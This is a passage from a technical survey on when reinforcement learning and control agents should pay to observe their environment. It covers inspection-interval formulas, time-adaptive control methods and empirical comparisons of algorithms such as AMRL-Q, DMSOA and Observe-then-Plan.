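Even with no discounting, one look would gain only 2.5, because its information is nearly worthless after 20 steps. How often the switch flips matters more than discounting. If it flipped with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, a look would be worth about 7.2, because what it revealed would stay true for longer.

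Reisinger and Tam solve a similar problem in which mistakes last. A machine earns 1 per step while its setting is right. The setting stays right for another step with probability $p$, and a wrong setting stays wrong until someone looks and corrects it. With $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the chance of a change is the same as for the switch, but looking is now worthwhile at any cost up to about 6.9. At a cost of 1, the best gap is five steps, compared with seven for the switch. The expected reward per step keeps falling towards zero during a gap, whereas a guess about the switch is always right with probability at least one half.

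### When unseen harm accumulates

Suppose a pump can fail without anyone noticing. Its *hazard rate* $\lambda$ is the chance of failure per minute while it is working. A failed pump costs $L$ per minute until an inspection finds the fault, and the repair is immediate and free. Each inspection costs $c$. How many minutes, $T$, should pass between inspections?

Inspections cost $c/T$ per minute. If the gap is short compared with the usual life of the pump, the chance of a failure during it is about $\lambda T$. A failure comes halfway through the gap on average and so goes unseen for $T/2$ minutes, which costs $LT/2$. The expected loss per gap is $\lambda T \cdot LT/2$, and dividing by $T$ gives the loss per minute. The total to minimise is

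$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{L\lambda T}{2}.$$

The first part falls as the gap grows and the second part rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{c}{T^2} + \frac{L\lambda}{2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}.$$

With $c = 1$, $\lambda = 0.001$ and $L = 2$, the best gap between inspections is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32 minutes. The average cost is then 0.063 per minute, half from inspections and half from undetected failures. Without inspections, the pump would eventually fail and lose 2 per minute from then on.

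Because of the square root, the best gap changes proportionally less than the quantities that determine it. An inspection that costs four times as much should happen half as often, and a fault that is a hundred times rarer should be checked for a tenth as often. Moderate errors in the gap also have a limited effect. A gap twice or half as long as the best one raises the average cost by only 25 per cent, and the operator would have to underestimate the hazard rate by a factor of four to make the gap twice too long. A gap ten times too long multiplies the cost by five.

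This is a standard problem in reliability engineering. *Mathematical Theory of Reliability*, a 1965 textbook by Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan, covers inspection policies that balance the cost of checks against the cost of undetected failures. Equal gaps between inspections are right for the pump because its hazard rate is constant, so a pump that passes inspection is as good as new. If the hazard rate rises with age, as it does for parts that wear out, inspections should become more frequent.

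Inspecting the pump, too, is worthwhile only up to a certain cost, but that limit is very high. A repaired pump works for 1,000 minutes on average and saves 2 per minute, so inspection can be worthwhile at any cost below 2,000. The square-root formula does not show this limit because it assumes that the gap between inspections is short. The limit is so high because inspecting the pump can end a loss that would otherwise continue indefinitely, whereas looking at the switch only provides information that is soon out of date.

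The pump and the switch also differ in what the agent must know to set the gap. For the switch, a designer can estimate everything needed from a record of past positions. For the pump, the gap depends on $\lambda$ and $L$, and the designer can only guess both if the fault has never happened. A learned controller that has never seen a failure cannot learn from its data that it should keep inspecting.

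### Reacting to events or scheduling the next look

Control engineers have two ways to avoid acting at every instant. In *event-triggered control*, as *When to Sense and Control?* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the controller measures the state at an arbitrarily high frequency but changes the control input only as often as stability requires. In *self-triggered control*, the controller uses its latest measurement to decide when to measure and act again, and does not monitor the system in between.

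In event-triggered monitoring of the pump, a pressure sensor is always on and alerts an engineer when the pressure drops. In self-triggered monitoring, an engineer inspects the pump, sees that it works and arranges to return in 32 minutes. The sensor detects a failure at once, which removes the loss from unseen failures, but it costs money to run. With the same figures, a perfect sensor is better if it costs less than 0.063 per minute, the average cost of inspecting at the best interval.

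Event-triggered control reduces how often a system acts or sends messages, but not how often it takes measurements. It suits systems in which sensing uses few resources and acting or communicating uses many, but it does not solve the problem of costly observation. Self-triggered control reduces both actions and measurements by using a forecast to decide how long to wait. How well it chooses the wait depends on the forecast's accuracy, and the system cannot detect an unexpected event until the wait ends.

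An agent that decides at every step whether to look is in effect self-triggered if it receives no information between looks. Each decision to keep waiting follows from what it knew at the last look, so it could have scheduled its next look then. An agent that sees its rewards at every step is different, because an unexpectedly low reward may prompt it to look early.

Papers do not use these names consistently. Reisinger and Tam note that Huang and Zhu call their version of the fixed-action model a "self-triggered MDP". *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) uses "event-triggered observations" for a controller that decides when to observe, which might well be called self-triggered in the older terms. That paper works out the best control when observations come at separate moments, and leaves the choice of those moments to future work.

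### Choosing the gap in continuous time

Most of the models so far divide time into steps, so someone has to set the step length before the agent can choose how long to wait between observations. If the steps are too long, the agent cannot react quickly when it needs to, and if they are too short, it has to make many decisions, most of them to do nothing new. Treven and colleagues point out that one fixed rate suits few real tasks. For example, a patient may need frequent checks when an illness begins and far fewer during recovery. *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) similarly argues that evenly spaced measurements during learning cannot adapt to how complex a system is.

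In continuous time, the agent can directly choose how long to wait between observations. *Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes with Controlled Observations* (Huang, Kavitha and Zhu, 2019) gives an algorithm that computes the best control and the best waiting time for each state the agent might observe. The algorithm extends value iteration, a standard method that improves its estimates of each state's value until they settle. Each round takes more computation than in ordinary value iteration because it has to search over waiting times as well as actions.

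Holt, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Active Observing in Continuous-time Control*, prove that regular observation is not always optimal. In their example, an agent takes noisy measurements of a quantity that grows exponentially away from zero, $s(t) = s(0)e^t$. Its only reward is 1 at the final time $T$ if it correctly identifies whether the quantity is positive or negative. The sign never changes but becomes easier to detect as the quantity grows, so the agent should save its measurements for the end. If $T = 3$, one measurement at the end is as informative as roughly 400 at the start, because the signal-to-noise ratio grows as $e^{2t}$.

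This proof relies on noisy measurements. With a perfect sensor, one observation at any time would reveal the sign, and the spacing of further observations would not matter. Irregular observation can still be right with a perfect sensor, as with Reisinger and Tam's walker, because how long the agent should wait depends on what it has just seen.

Holt and colleagues also built a practical method. It learns a model of the system from past records, simulates possible futures and schedules the next observation for when the predicted rewards start to vary by more than a set threshold. In a simulation of cancer treatment, it observed more often at some stages of the disease than at others. Holt and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic and leave the optimal method as an open problem. Variation in predicted reward is a plausible but imperfect signal, because an observation is worthwhile only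 if its result could change the treatment.

Treven and colleagues instead put the observation cost into the agent's objective. In their framework, TaCoS (time-adaptive control and sensing), the policy chooses an action and how long to apply it. The agent holds the action for that time, then measures the state and chooses again. Each such *interaction* either has a cost or counts toward a fixed limit. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP once the state includes the time remaining and, if there is a limit, the number of interactions used. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous states and actions can then solve it.

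One test used a pendulum that the agent has to swing up and balance. A penalty of 0.1 per interaction reduced the number of interactions from 200 to 24. The agent applied full force for long stretches on the way up, when the right action was obvious, and measured more often at the top, where a small error would soon make the pendulum fall. It could still complete the task when limited to five interactions.

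The advantage over evenly spaced interactions was greatest when the budget was small and the system settled by itself, like a pendulum coming to rest hanging down or a greenhouse reaching a steady climate. In the greenhouse, the agent could skip most of its interactions without performing worse. The agent generally interacted more often when there was more random disturbance, as one would expect if its forecasts went out of date sooner.

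Each interaction in TaCoS combines a measurement with a change of action, so an agent that could follow a planned sequence of forces without looking might control the pendulum with fewer observations than the 24 interactions. Combining the two is realistic for a doctor who adjusts treatment only at appointments, but it restricts a robot that could otherwise change its motor commands freely.

In the earlier *Efficient Exploration in Continuous-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Treven, Hübotter and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that can change its control continuously and chooses only when to measure. They showed that choosing these times adaptively lets the agent learn from significantly fewer measurements, while its regret still grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

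*Continuous-Time Dynamic Decision Making with Costly Information* (2024) replaces separate looks with a continuous flow of information that the agent can buy at any rate. Under the best policy, the gap is the period before uncertainty exceeds a threshold, when the agent buys nothing. Above the threshold, the agent buys information continuously, and faster the more uncertain it is.

Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025) present the most recent extension of TaCoS in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*. Their algorithm, COMBRL, learns a model of how the system changes and gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where that model is uncertain. They combined it with TaCoS on the pendulum and on a simulated remote-controlled car, with a penalty of 0.1 and 0.4 per interaction. In both tasks, the combination matched or exceeded the returns of COMBRL at a fixed rate,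 with fewer interactions. It also did at least as well as OTaCoS, the model-based learner that Treven and colleagues designed for TaCoS.

The new method also trained faster in a separate pendulum test at a fixed rate, taking about 11 minutes compared with 31 for the earlier algorithm on which OTaCoS builds. Its time-adaptive runs lasted only 20 episodes for the pendulum and 70 for the car, whereas Treven and colleagues had needed about 6,000 and 2,000 with a general-purpose algorithm that learns no model.

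According to the theory behind COMBRL, an agent must measure more often as training goes on if it is eventually to match the best continuous-time policy, for instance once in the first episode and a hundred times in the hundredth. With a fixed number of measurements per episode, its uncertainty about what happens between them does not shrink fast enough. An agent may therefore need frequent measurements during training to learn how few it needs afterwards.

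## How do agents learn when to look, and how well do they do it?

The schedules in the last two sections relied on known transition probabilities and hazard rates. A learning agent starts without them, and the observations it is trying to avoid are also the data it learns from. In a survey, Bellinger and colleagues found that existing methods differ in how the agent declines to look, what it acts on when it has not looked, how the reward discourages looking, and whether the agent uses one policy or two to make its choices.

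### Declining to look

The most common method is to double the list of actions. In the sepsis simulator, each of the eight treatment combinations becomes two actions, one with a test and one without, and the agent learns which of the sixteen to choose. Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, packaged this as software that wraps around standard test problems, so that ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks to estimate values or pick actions, can learn when to measure without modification. The doubling does not carry over easily to continuous actions such as a steering angle.

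The list also grows quickly when there are several things to measure. Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, trained an agent to manage a simulated wheat field. Each week it picks one of seven fertiliser doses and decides which of six measurements to take, so there are $7 \times 2^6 = 448$ combinations. Their agent picks a dose and makes six separate yes-or-no choices instead of choosing from a single list.

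Other agents, as in TaCoS, choose how long to continue an action and look again when that time is up. The agent in *Learning When to Act* (2026) similarly adjusts how long it waits after every decision, and acts sooner when its predicted trajectories diverge. Agents of this kind make fewer decisions as well as fewer observations.

### What the agent acts on instead

The simplest substitute for a missing observation is the previous one. In the 2021 design, which later work calls OSMBOA (one-step memory-based observationless agent), the agent receives its last reading again with a flag marking it as stale.

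The flag shows that the reading is old but not how old, so the agent receives the same input whether it has skipped one observation or several in a row. A policy that always responds to the same input in the same way must look again after one skipped observation or never look again. Both patterns appeared in the experiments. On Cartpole, a test problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, the agent alternated between measuring and not measuring. On Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft fires its engines to reach a landing pad, the agent stopped measuring altogether near the ground.

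In Cartpole, the agent measured about as often when the cost of measuring tripled. The agent earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps, so one that balances the pole throughout and measures at every step scores 180, 160 and 140 at costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per measurement. Bellinger and colleagues report median best scores of 190.03, 180.07 and 170.10, which all correspond to about 100 measurements in 200 steps.

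Recurrent networks remove this restriction because they carry information from one step to the next, so they can track how long ago the agent looked and what it has done since. At a cost of 0.3, a recurrent agent balanced the pole with only a few measurements per episode. But its results varied more from run to run, and on harder problems this variation noticeably lowered its average performance.

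An agent can also predict the state when it doesn't observe it. AMRL-Q, the 2020 algorithm that introduced the costed return, assumes that the environment is in the most likely next state. Krale and colleagues point out that this guess can be almost worthless. If an action leads to one of ten states with nearly equal probability, the guess is right little more than a tenth of the time.

A belief keeps all the possibilities in play. Nam and colleagues built one into ACNO-A2C, their algorithm for continuous states, as a set of weighted guesses called *particles*. At each step, the algorithm updates them in one of two ways:

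1. If the agent looks, every particle takes the observed state and all get equal weight.
2. If it does not look, each particle draws a next state from a learned model of the transitions, with a weight that depends on how probable the model considers that state.

A recurrent network then condenses the particles into a list of numbers, which the agent uses to choose its action. The transition model learns only from the steps when the agent looked, by comparing its prediction with the observed state.

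ACNO-A2C modifies DVRL, an earlier algorithm for general POMDPs that has to learn that an empty observation carries no information. Nam and colleagues compared the two on Cartpole, with an observation cost of 0.4, and on Mountain Hike, with a cost of 0.5. In Mountain Hike, the agent tries to follow a ridge despite random disturbances. Over five runs, ACNO-A2C reached a better final policy on average, in nearly half the time DVRL took to reach its best.

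Gao and colleagues also used particles for their health app, but their estimates can improve between surveys. Each particle is a possible history of the user's commitment, and it loses weight if the user's visible behaviour the next day would be unlikely under that history. The agent also has to estimate how users respond in general, so every day it draws new values for those unknown quantities for each particle, based on that particle's history.

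### Paying for full observation first

In Nam and colleagues' continuous tasks, an agent that observed at every step learned faster than ACNO-A2C on Mountain Hike and about as fast on Cartpole, but it ended with a worse policy because it kept incurring the observation cost. Its fast early learning suggests observing at every step early in training and less often later.

The main reason to look at every step during exploration is that the agent can count a transition only if it sees the states before and after it. An agent that looks at a random half of the steps records only about a quarter of the transitions. With a model built from the full record, the agent has a more accurate belief about the current state when it later skips observations, so it can better judge when another look is worthwhile. It keeps this model after exploration ends and it no longer looks at every step.

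Nam and colleagues' *Observe-then-Plan* completely separates learning a model from planning. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent observes every step and uses an exploration algorithm called EULER to seek out states and actions it has rarely tried. It then estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from its counts and passes them to POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures and picks the action that does best on average. From then on, the planner chooses whether to look in the same way it chooses any other action.

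With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a largest reward of $R_{\max}$, the method is near-optimal, to within $\epsilon$, after a number of episodes that grows no faster than

$$\frac{S^5 A^2 H^5 R_{\max}^3}{\epsilon^3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For the sepsis simulator, with 720 states and five steps, the numerator alone exceeds $10^{19}$. Nam and colleagues explored for 1,000 episodes, so the theorem says nothing useful about how well the agent should do in their experiment.

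The table compares Observe-then-Plan with three alternatives. ACNO-POMCP uses the same planner but observes selectively from the start and updates its model as it goes. A recurrent Q-network treats the task as a general POMDP, and the third agent observes at every step. Each figure is the average return over three training runs after 2,000 episodes, minus observation costs.

| Method | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.05 |
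|---|---|---|
| Observe-then-Plan | 0.754 | 0.740 |
| ACNO-POMCP | 0.602 | 0.625 |
| Recurrent Q-network | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Always observe | 0.492 | 0.638 |
| Keep the patient alive and in hospital, without tests | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Only Observe-then-Plan beat the last row.

Nam and colleagues do not report how often each agent tested the patient, but Observe-then-Plan probably tested rarely, because its return did not rise when the cost of a test was halved. The same change raised the return of the agent that always observes by 0.146, close to the 0.139 that it saves on tests. Without any test costs, that agent's return would have been about 0.77, only slightly more than Observe-then-Plan's return with test costs included. A good treatment policy in this simulator therefore seems to need few tests, and much of Observe-then-Plan's advantage came from testing less.

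The comparison with ACNO-POMCP favours early observation, but the two methods also explored differently. Observe-then-Plan used EULER, while ACNO-POMCP occasionally tried a random action, so better exploration may explain part of the difference.

The final returns also leave out the reward lost during training. In the first 1,000 episodes, ACNO-POMCP and the recurrent network had higher returns than the agents that observed everything. Testing at every step subtracts 0.277 from each episode's return, or 277 over the exploration phase. If Observe-then-Plan then gains 0.152 more per episode than ACNO-POMCP, it needs about 1,800 further episodes to make up for those tests. That is worthwhile for a policy that will treat many thousands of patients, but not for a short trial. Nam and colleagues add that exploring on real intensive-care patients may be unethical, and suggest learning from existing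 records instead.

### Dyna-ATMQ and the frozen lake

Dyna-ATMQ, an algorithm by Krale and colleagues, spreads the measurements it makes for learning over the course of training. It chooses its control action with the act-then-measure rule, then decides whether to measure. It measures to learn if it has recorded the action's outcome in the current state fewer than 20 times and is certain of that state, which it must be to count the transition. Otherwise, it measures only if the measuring value is zero or more.

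Two other techniques speed up learning. At first, the agent treats rarely tried actions as if they earned the highest possible reward, which encourages it to try them. After each real step, it also updates its values using 25 simulated steps from its own model, a method called Dyna. Krale and colleagues call the version without simulated steps ATMQ.

They first tested the algorithms on the earlier problem with repeated attempts, setting the success probability to 0.8. At a measurement cost of 0.05, Dyna-ATMQ scored 0.93 out of a possible 0.94, and Observe-then-Plan matched the optimum. At a cost of 0.10, Dyna-ATMQ scored 0.86 out of a possible 0.875, but Observe-then-Plan stopped measuring and scored 0.81.

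All the algorithms stopped measuring at some costs below 0.16, where measuring is still worthwhile. Krale and colleagues suggest that the cause is small errors in the learned values, which matter most when measuring and not measuring are nearly equal in value. Discounting probably contributed too. The threshold of 0.16 assumes no discounting, but the agents discounted by 0.95 per step, which lowers the threshold to $0.95^3 \times 0.16$, or about 0.14.

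In the second test, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid with holes in it and earns 1 if it reaches the goal. Each measurement costs 0.05. On the "semi-slippery" version, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses but has an even chance of sliding two squares instead of one. The table shows the average score and number of measurements per episode over five runs on a four-by-four grid.

| Method | Predictable ice | Semi-slippery ice | Slippery ice |
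|---|---|---|---|
| ATMQ | 1.00 (0 looks) | 0.75 (2.65 looks) | 0.02 (0.76 looks) |
| Dyna-ATMQ | 1.00 (0 looks) | 0.65 (2.95 looks) | 0.03 (0.93 looks) |
| AMRL-Q | 1.00 (0 looks) | 0.41 (0 looks) | 0.03 (0 looks) |
| Observe-then-Plan | 1.00 (0 looks) | 0.40 (0 looks) | 0.04 (0 looks) |

On predictable ice, no agent needed to look, and none did. On semi-slippery ice, ATMQ had about 0.13 deducted from its reward for measurements, so it must have reached the goal in about 88 per cent of episodes. The two methods that never looked reached it in about 40 per cent. This is the clearest case among these experiments of observations adding much more reward than was deducted for them.

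Every method failed on slippery ice, where the agent is as likely to slide to either side as to go where it intends. The failures may be partly due to the task itself, because the penalty for 20 measurements cancels the reward for reaching the goal, and the agent can rarely predict where a move will take it.

Observe-then-Plan did best on sepsis and poorly here, but the two studies are not directly comparable because Krale and colleagues used their own altered version of the code. That version took too long to run on larger grids, whereas ATMQ and Dyna-ATMQ still ran. ATMQ's and Dyna-ATMQ's scores fell quickly as the grid grew, but they stayed above zero on much larger grids than AMRL-Q's did.

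### Two networks and repeated actions

Bellinger and colleagues' 2023 agent, DMSOA (Deep Dynamic Multi-Step Observationless Agent), uses two networks. The first takes the latest observation and picks a control action. The second takes the observation and that action, and picks how many times to repeat the action. The agent measures only after the last repetition, so it bases every choice on a fresh observation and needs no belief state or memory.

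The drawback is a coarser signal about the task. DMSOA receives a small bonus for each step it skips and the task reward only for the step it measures, so it can miss good or bad results while repeating an action for many steps.

Bellinger and colleagues trained DMSOA and OSMBOA 20 times each on three standard control problems, Cartpole, Lunar Lander and Acrobot. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing up past a line. The table shows the number of unmeasured steps per measured step and the resulting average gap between measurements.

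| Task | DMSOA: unmeasured steps per measured step | DMSOA: average gap | OSMBOA: unmeasured steps per measured step | OSMBOA: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1.27 | 2.3 steps | 0.37 | 1.4 steps |
| Acrobot | 0.45 | 1.5 steps | 1.03 | 2.0 steps |
| Lunar Lander | 1.56 | 2.6 steps | 0.33 | 1.3 steps |

DMSOA balanced the pole for longer than OSMBOA, swung the arm up sooner and landed the spacecraft more often. It observed more often than OSMBOA on Acrobot, the arm task, so fewer observations do not indicate a better policy. OSMBOA had a slightly higher costed return on Lunar Lander, but only because its flights lasted longer.

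The final test was the video game Pong, where the agent sees the screen and has to hit a ball past its opponent's paddle. Each episode has 21 matches, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each win and 0.001 for each skipped observation. DMSOA won significantly more matches, made fewer observations and earned a higher costed return.

Once OSMBOA reached a position from which it expected to win, it stopped looking for the rest of the match. This riskier strategy saved more observations than DMSOA's when the forecast was right, but generally lost the match when the forecast was wrong. Bellinger and colleagues found this surprising, but it is one of only two stable patterns for an agent that cannot tell how old its last reading is.

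DMSOA's advantage does not show that two policies are better than one, because the agents also differ in whether they can repeat an action without choosing it again. TaCoS also copes with long gaps using a single policy. Gao and colleagues learn the two choices separately for a different reason, which is that their agent has different information when it decides on a survey than when it decides on a walking suggestion. They found learning more stable when the values for walking suggestions did not depend on the values for surveys.

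### How long are the gaps?

In the three control problems, the average gap is at most 2.6 steps, and DMSOA's longest gaps are three steps. A step in the standard Cartpole simulation lasts 0.02 seconds, so a three-step gap lasts only 0.06 seconds. The sepsis episodes last only five steps, so gaps there can't be longer than that.

With TaCoS, the pendulum agent that reduced its interactions from 200 to 24 waited about eight of the original steps on average, and the one limited to five interactions waited about 40. But these counts depend on how finely the designer divides time. When Treven and colleagues made the steps much shorter, standard algorithms performed worse, while TaCoS performed as well as before because it can hold an action for the same length of time however short the smallest step is.

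Real gaps can be far longer than any of these. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), which proposes reinforcement learning for chronic disease, notes that home monitors can report blood pressure daily or almost continuously, while patients typically have the HbA1c test for long-term blood sugar once a quarter. The agent partly controls these gaps by ordering tests or starting home monitoring, but the paper's framework does not show what schedule an agent would learn.

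The wheat agent offers better evidence about long gaps. Baja and colleagues ran it through a simulated season of 47 weeks, from sowing in October to harvest in September. They trained it on the weather of odd-numbered years from 1990 to 2022 and tested it on the even-numbered ones, with ten training runs for each set of costs. The agent has a recurrent network. It always sees the weather and the crop's stage of development, but every other measurement has a cost in kilograms of wheat per hectare: 5 for leaf area or soil moisture, 20 for the nitrogen in the soil or taken up by the crop, and 25 for total plant mass.

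At these costs, the agent measured leaf area 5.5 times a season, soil moisture 4.8 times, and each of the other quantities less than once. It took fewer than 12 measurements in total, so at least 35 of the 47 weeks passed without any. Because the measurements tended to cluster, some gaps must have lasted well over a month.

The agent's median yield was 7.46 tonnes per hectare, compared with 7.86 for an agent that saw everything for free and 7.21 for one that saw only the weather and growth stage. The more important benefit was reliability, as the middle half of the yields spanned 1.09 tonnes with measurements and 3.82 without. A few measurements therefore seem to have prevented many of the bad seasons. When every measurement cost 60, the agent almost never measured, its median yield fell to 6.63, and the range of the middle half widened to 4.35.

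The gain over ordinary farming was smaller. A fixed schedule of three equal doses, with no measurements, yielded 7.30 tonnes with the same spread of 1.09. After subtracting the cost of its measurements, about 0.08 tonnes per hectare, the agent was roughly 0.08 tonnes ahead, or one per cent. The simulation leaves out pests and disease, which a farmer might notice on a visit to the field but the agent could not.

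### Where agents choose to look

Agents often look when their next action matters most and is hardest to choose in advance. In Pong, both DMSOA and OSMBOA looked less while the ball was moving away from their paddle, and more when it was near either paddle. In Acrobot, both skipped observations when the arm started to swing back towards the goal, where it is safe to push that way without checking.

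Agents' looking patterns are less consistent near the end of a task. In the 2021 experiments, the memoryless agent looked often in Acrobot as the arm approached the line, and Bellinger and colleagues attributed this to small differences in action mattering more there. In the 2023 experiments, both agents looked less in the last quarter of the episode, perhaps because the two studies rewarded skipping differently. In both studies, Lunar Lander agents largely stopped looking near the ground. Early in the flight, OSMBOA looked on almost every step, while DMSOA often waited two or three steps. An explanation of one agent's behaviour may therefore apply more to that agent and its reward than to the task.

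As a check, Baja and colleagues included a measurement in the wheat experiment that returned only a random number. When measurements were free, the agent took this one about as often as the others, roughly every second week, so the frequency of its measurements didn't show which ones were informative. At realistic costs, it almost stopped taking the random measurement and concentrated on leaf area and soil moisture. It usually started measuring near flowering, a critical stage for the grain, and shifted its schedule when a cold winter delayed the crop.

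Agents can also learn where to point a sensor that is always on. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes work by Shang and Ryoo, whose agents control their view separately from their movements. The agents earned extra reward for views that revealed the effects of their own actions. They learned to fix on objects and track them, and did better than agents that looked at random or scanned systematically. With blurred peripheral vision added, they outscored agents that saw the whole screen across the Atari games in the study, so restricting an agent's view can improve its performance as well as save effort.

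Learned policies don't always choose observations better than simpler methods do. *Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) trained a policy to choose which of five sensors to switch on while tracking ships. In the zone with the best coverage, the policy's error was about 5 metres, similar to the error with all five sensors on, but another selection method did equally well.

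*SPARROW* (2026) gives a comparison from planning. Its robot can spend time identifying an obstacle before deciding whether to wait or take another route. On one of two maps, obstacles cleared so quickly that identifying them saved little more time than it took. The robot used this option only 0.7 times per episode, and removing it changed travel time by less than the margin of error.

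## Why do some agents look too rarely, or never?

Observing rarely can be the right choice, so the number of observations alone cannot show whether an agent has gone wrong. It has gone wrong if it skips observations that it would make with a correct model of the world and correct values for the observation cost and the losses it is trying to avoid. Even a correct model gives only the probability of an event, not the time it will happen. An engineer who used such a model and correct values to schedule the next pump inspection in 32 minutes still chose well, even if the pump fails after one minute.

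*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) compares an AI agent before and after training on tasks in which information has a price. Training made the agent look less in one task and more in another. In the first, the agent could inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. The untrained agent inspected all of them for 134, chose an option worth 93.29 and lost 40.71. The trained agent stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and kept 66.29 from the same option. The six inspections it skipped would have cost 107, more than the option was worth. In the second task, the untrained agent began stocking a shop before it had checked how the profits on all eight items would develop, and later could not afford the item it knew would become valuable. The trained agent checked all eight items before stocking any.

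The measuring value is the benefit of choosing later actions with knowledge of the state, minus the observation cost. An agent will look too rarely if its learning rule leaves out that benefit, a designer sets the observation cost too high, its probabilities make the result of looking seem predictable, or its rewards leave out part of the damage that looking could prevent.

### An update that leaves out the benefit

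AMRL-Q stores two values for each control action in each state, one with a measurement and one without. In Krale and colleagues' account of the algorithm, it updates both after every step:

$$Q(s,\langle a,m\rangle) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,\langle a,m\rangle) + \alpha\Big[r - C(m) + \gamma \max_{a',m'} Q(s',\langle a',m'\rangle)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $s'$ is the observed next state or, after a skip, the most likely one. Both updates use the same $r$ and the same $s'$, so they differ only in the cost. Let $D$ be the value of not measuring minus the value of measuring. Each update then changes it to

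$$D \leftarrow (1-\alpha)D + \alpha c,$$

which moves $D$ towards $c$. The algorithm therefore always arrives at a measuring value of $-c$, as if knowing the state never helped.

AMRL-Q measures at first only because its designers gave the measuring actions higher initial values. With a learning rate of 0.1, an initial advantage of 0.1 and a measurement cost of 0.05, not measuring has the higher value from the eleventh update of a given state and action. At a cost of 0.2, this happens at the fourth update. A larger initial advantage only delays the change. On a simulated slippery frozen lake where the largest reward was 1, Bellinger and colleagues used an initial advantage of 10, and the agent began to abandon measurement after about 1,000 episodes.

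The update printed in their 2020 paper changes only the value of the pair the agent chose. This removes the exact cancellation but leaves a related fault. In the task with repeated attempts, where the first action succeeds with probability 0.8 and a measurement costs 0.05, an agent that has always measured has learned that the good state is worth 1 and measuring is worth about 0.94. If it now skips a measurement, it assumes it has reached the good state and gives the skip a value of 1, although skipping is really worth 0.8. The failures that follow lower the value stored for the good state, so the agent attributes the loss to that state instead of to the missing measurement.

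In a predictable world, the correct value of measuring is $-c$, so Bellinger and colleagues could present the move away from measuring as a success. On a chain of states where every move had a predictable result, their agent replaced all its measurements with estimates in fewer than 30 episodes and still reached the goal. When moves sometimes went the wrong way, an agent with a very small head start began to rely on its estimates before they were accurate. On average, it then needed more steps and also more measurements.

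In Krale and colleagues' version of the repeated-attempts task, AMRL-Q never measured at any of the three measurement costs in their results table. At the lowest cost, 0.05, it scored 0.82, while the best methods measured and scored 0.94. They point out that the possible loss has no upper limit, even when the measurement cost is low, because a wrong guess about the state can reduce the reward by any amount. To fix this, they compute the value of measuring from the agent's belief, which restores the missing benefit, and require some measurements early in training.

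### Paying the agent to skip

Designers can discourage looking by subtracting reward for each observation or by adding reward for each skipped one. Bellinger and colleagues chose the second approach for DMSOA. On Cartpole, the agent receives a reward of 1.1 for an unmeasured step and 1 for a measured step, and the episode ends when the pole falls or after 200 steps.

An agent that balances the pole to the end receives 200 if it measures at every step, and would receive 220 if it could do so without measuring. An agent that never measured would have to keep the pole up for 182 steps to match one that always did. Each skipped measurement gains 0.1, but a fall ends the episode and forfeits all later rewards. With 100 steps to go, the agent would lose at least 100. Ignoring discounting, a skip is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a fall. For most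 of the episode, the bonus therefore encourages only safe skips. With five steps left, a skip would be worthwhile at an added risk of up to 2 percentage points, but the standard Cartpole observation does not include the time, so the agent cannot easily exploit this.

A bonus for not looking can do more damage when the agent influences how long the task lasts. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 1 and ends the task, that each step without a look earns 0.02, and that the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that wanders forever without looking collects $0.02/(1-0.99) = 2$, so it has no reason to go to the goal. If each look carried a penalty of 0.02 instead, wandering without looking would earn nothing.

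Lunar Lander has a milder form of this problem. The agent earns a bonus of 0.1 for each step it doesn't measure, so a flight of 400 steps can earn almost 40 in bonuses, compared with 100 for landing. The bonus also replaces the task reward for that step. Firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 from the reward on a measured step, so an agent that fires it without measuring scores 0.4 more for burning the same fuel. A designer who withholds rewards in this way must still apply the crash penalty on unmeasured steps.

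Bellinger and colleagues warn that if the bonus is too large, the agent may never measure and may fail at the task. They suggest a bonus slightly above the ordinary reward for a step. For more complicated rewards, they suggest starting from the average reward of an agent that moves at random and adjusting it. Neither figure depends on what an observation costs. If a Cartpole observation really cost 0.01, a bonus of 0.1 would be ten times too large, and the agent would skip some observations it should make, even though skipping them maximises the reward it receives.

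Bellinger and colleagues' 2021 software subtracts a user-defined cost from the reward for each measurement. This avoids the incentive to prolong a task that a bonus for each skipped measurement can create. If every episode has the same length and the agent still receives its task reward, the cost and an equal bonus favour the same policy, because the total rewards differ only by a constant.

### Planning for the worst

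An agent with the correct observation cost may still undervalue observing if it plans for the worst case. Krale and colleagues study this in *robust active-measuring MDPs*, which are like ACNO-MDPs except that the agent knows only a range for each transition probability, such as 0.5 to 0.9. The agent plans as if an opponent, called nature, picked the values in these ranges that minimize its return.

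In the earlier example of the lucky and unlucky states, this stopped the agent from looking. Suppose that the risky action now gains or loses 1 and a measurement costs 0.2. If $p$ is the probability of the unlucky state, the agent has three plans:

| Plan | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Take the risky action without measuring | $1 - 2p$ |
| Take the safe action without measuring | $0$ |
| Measure, then take the better action | $(1-p) - 0.2$ |

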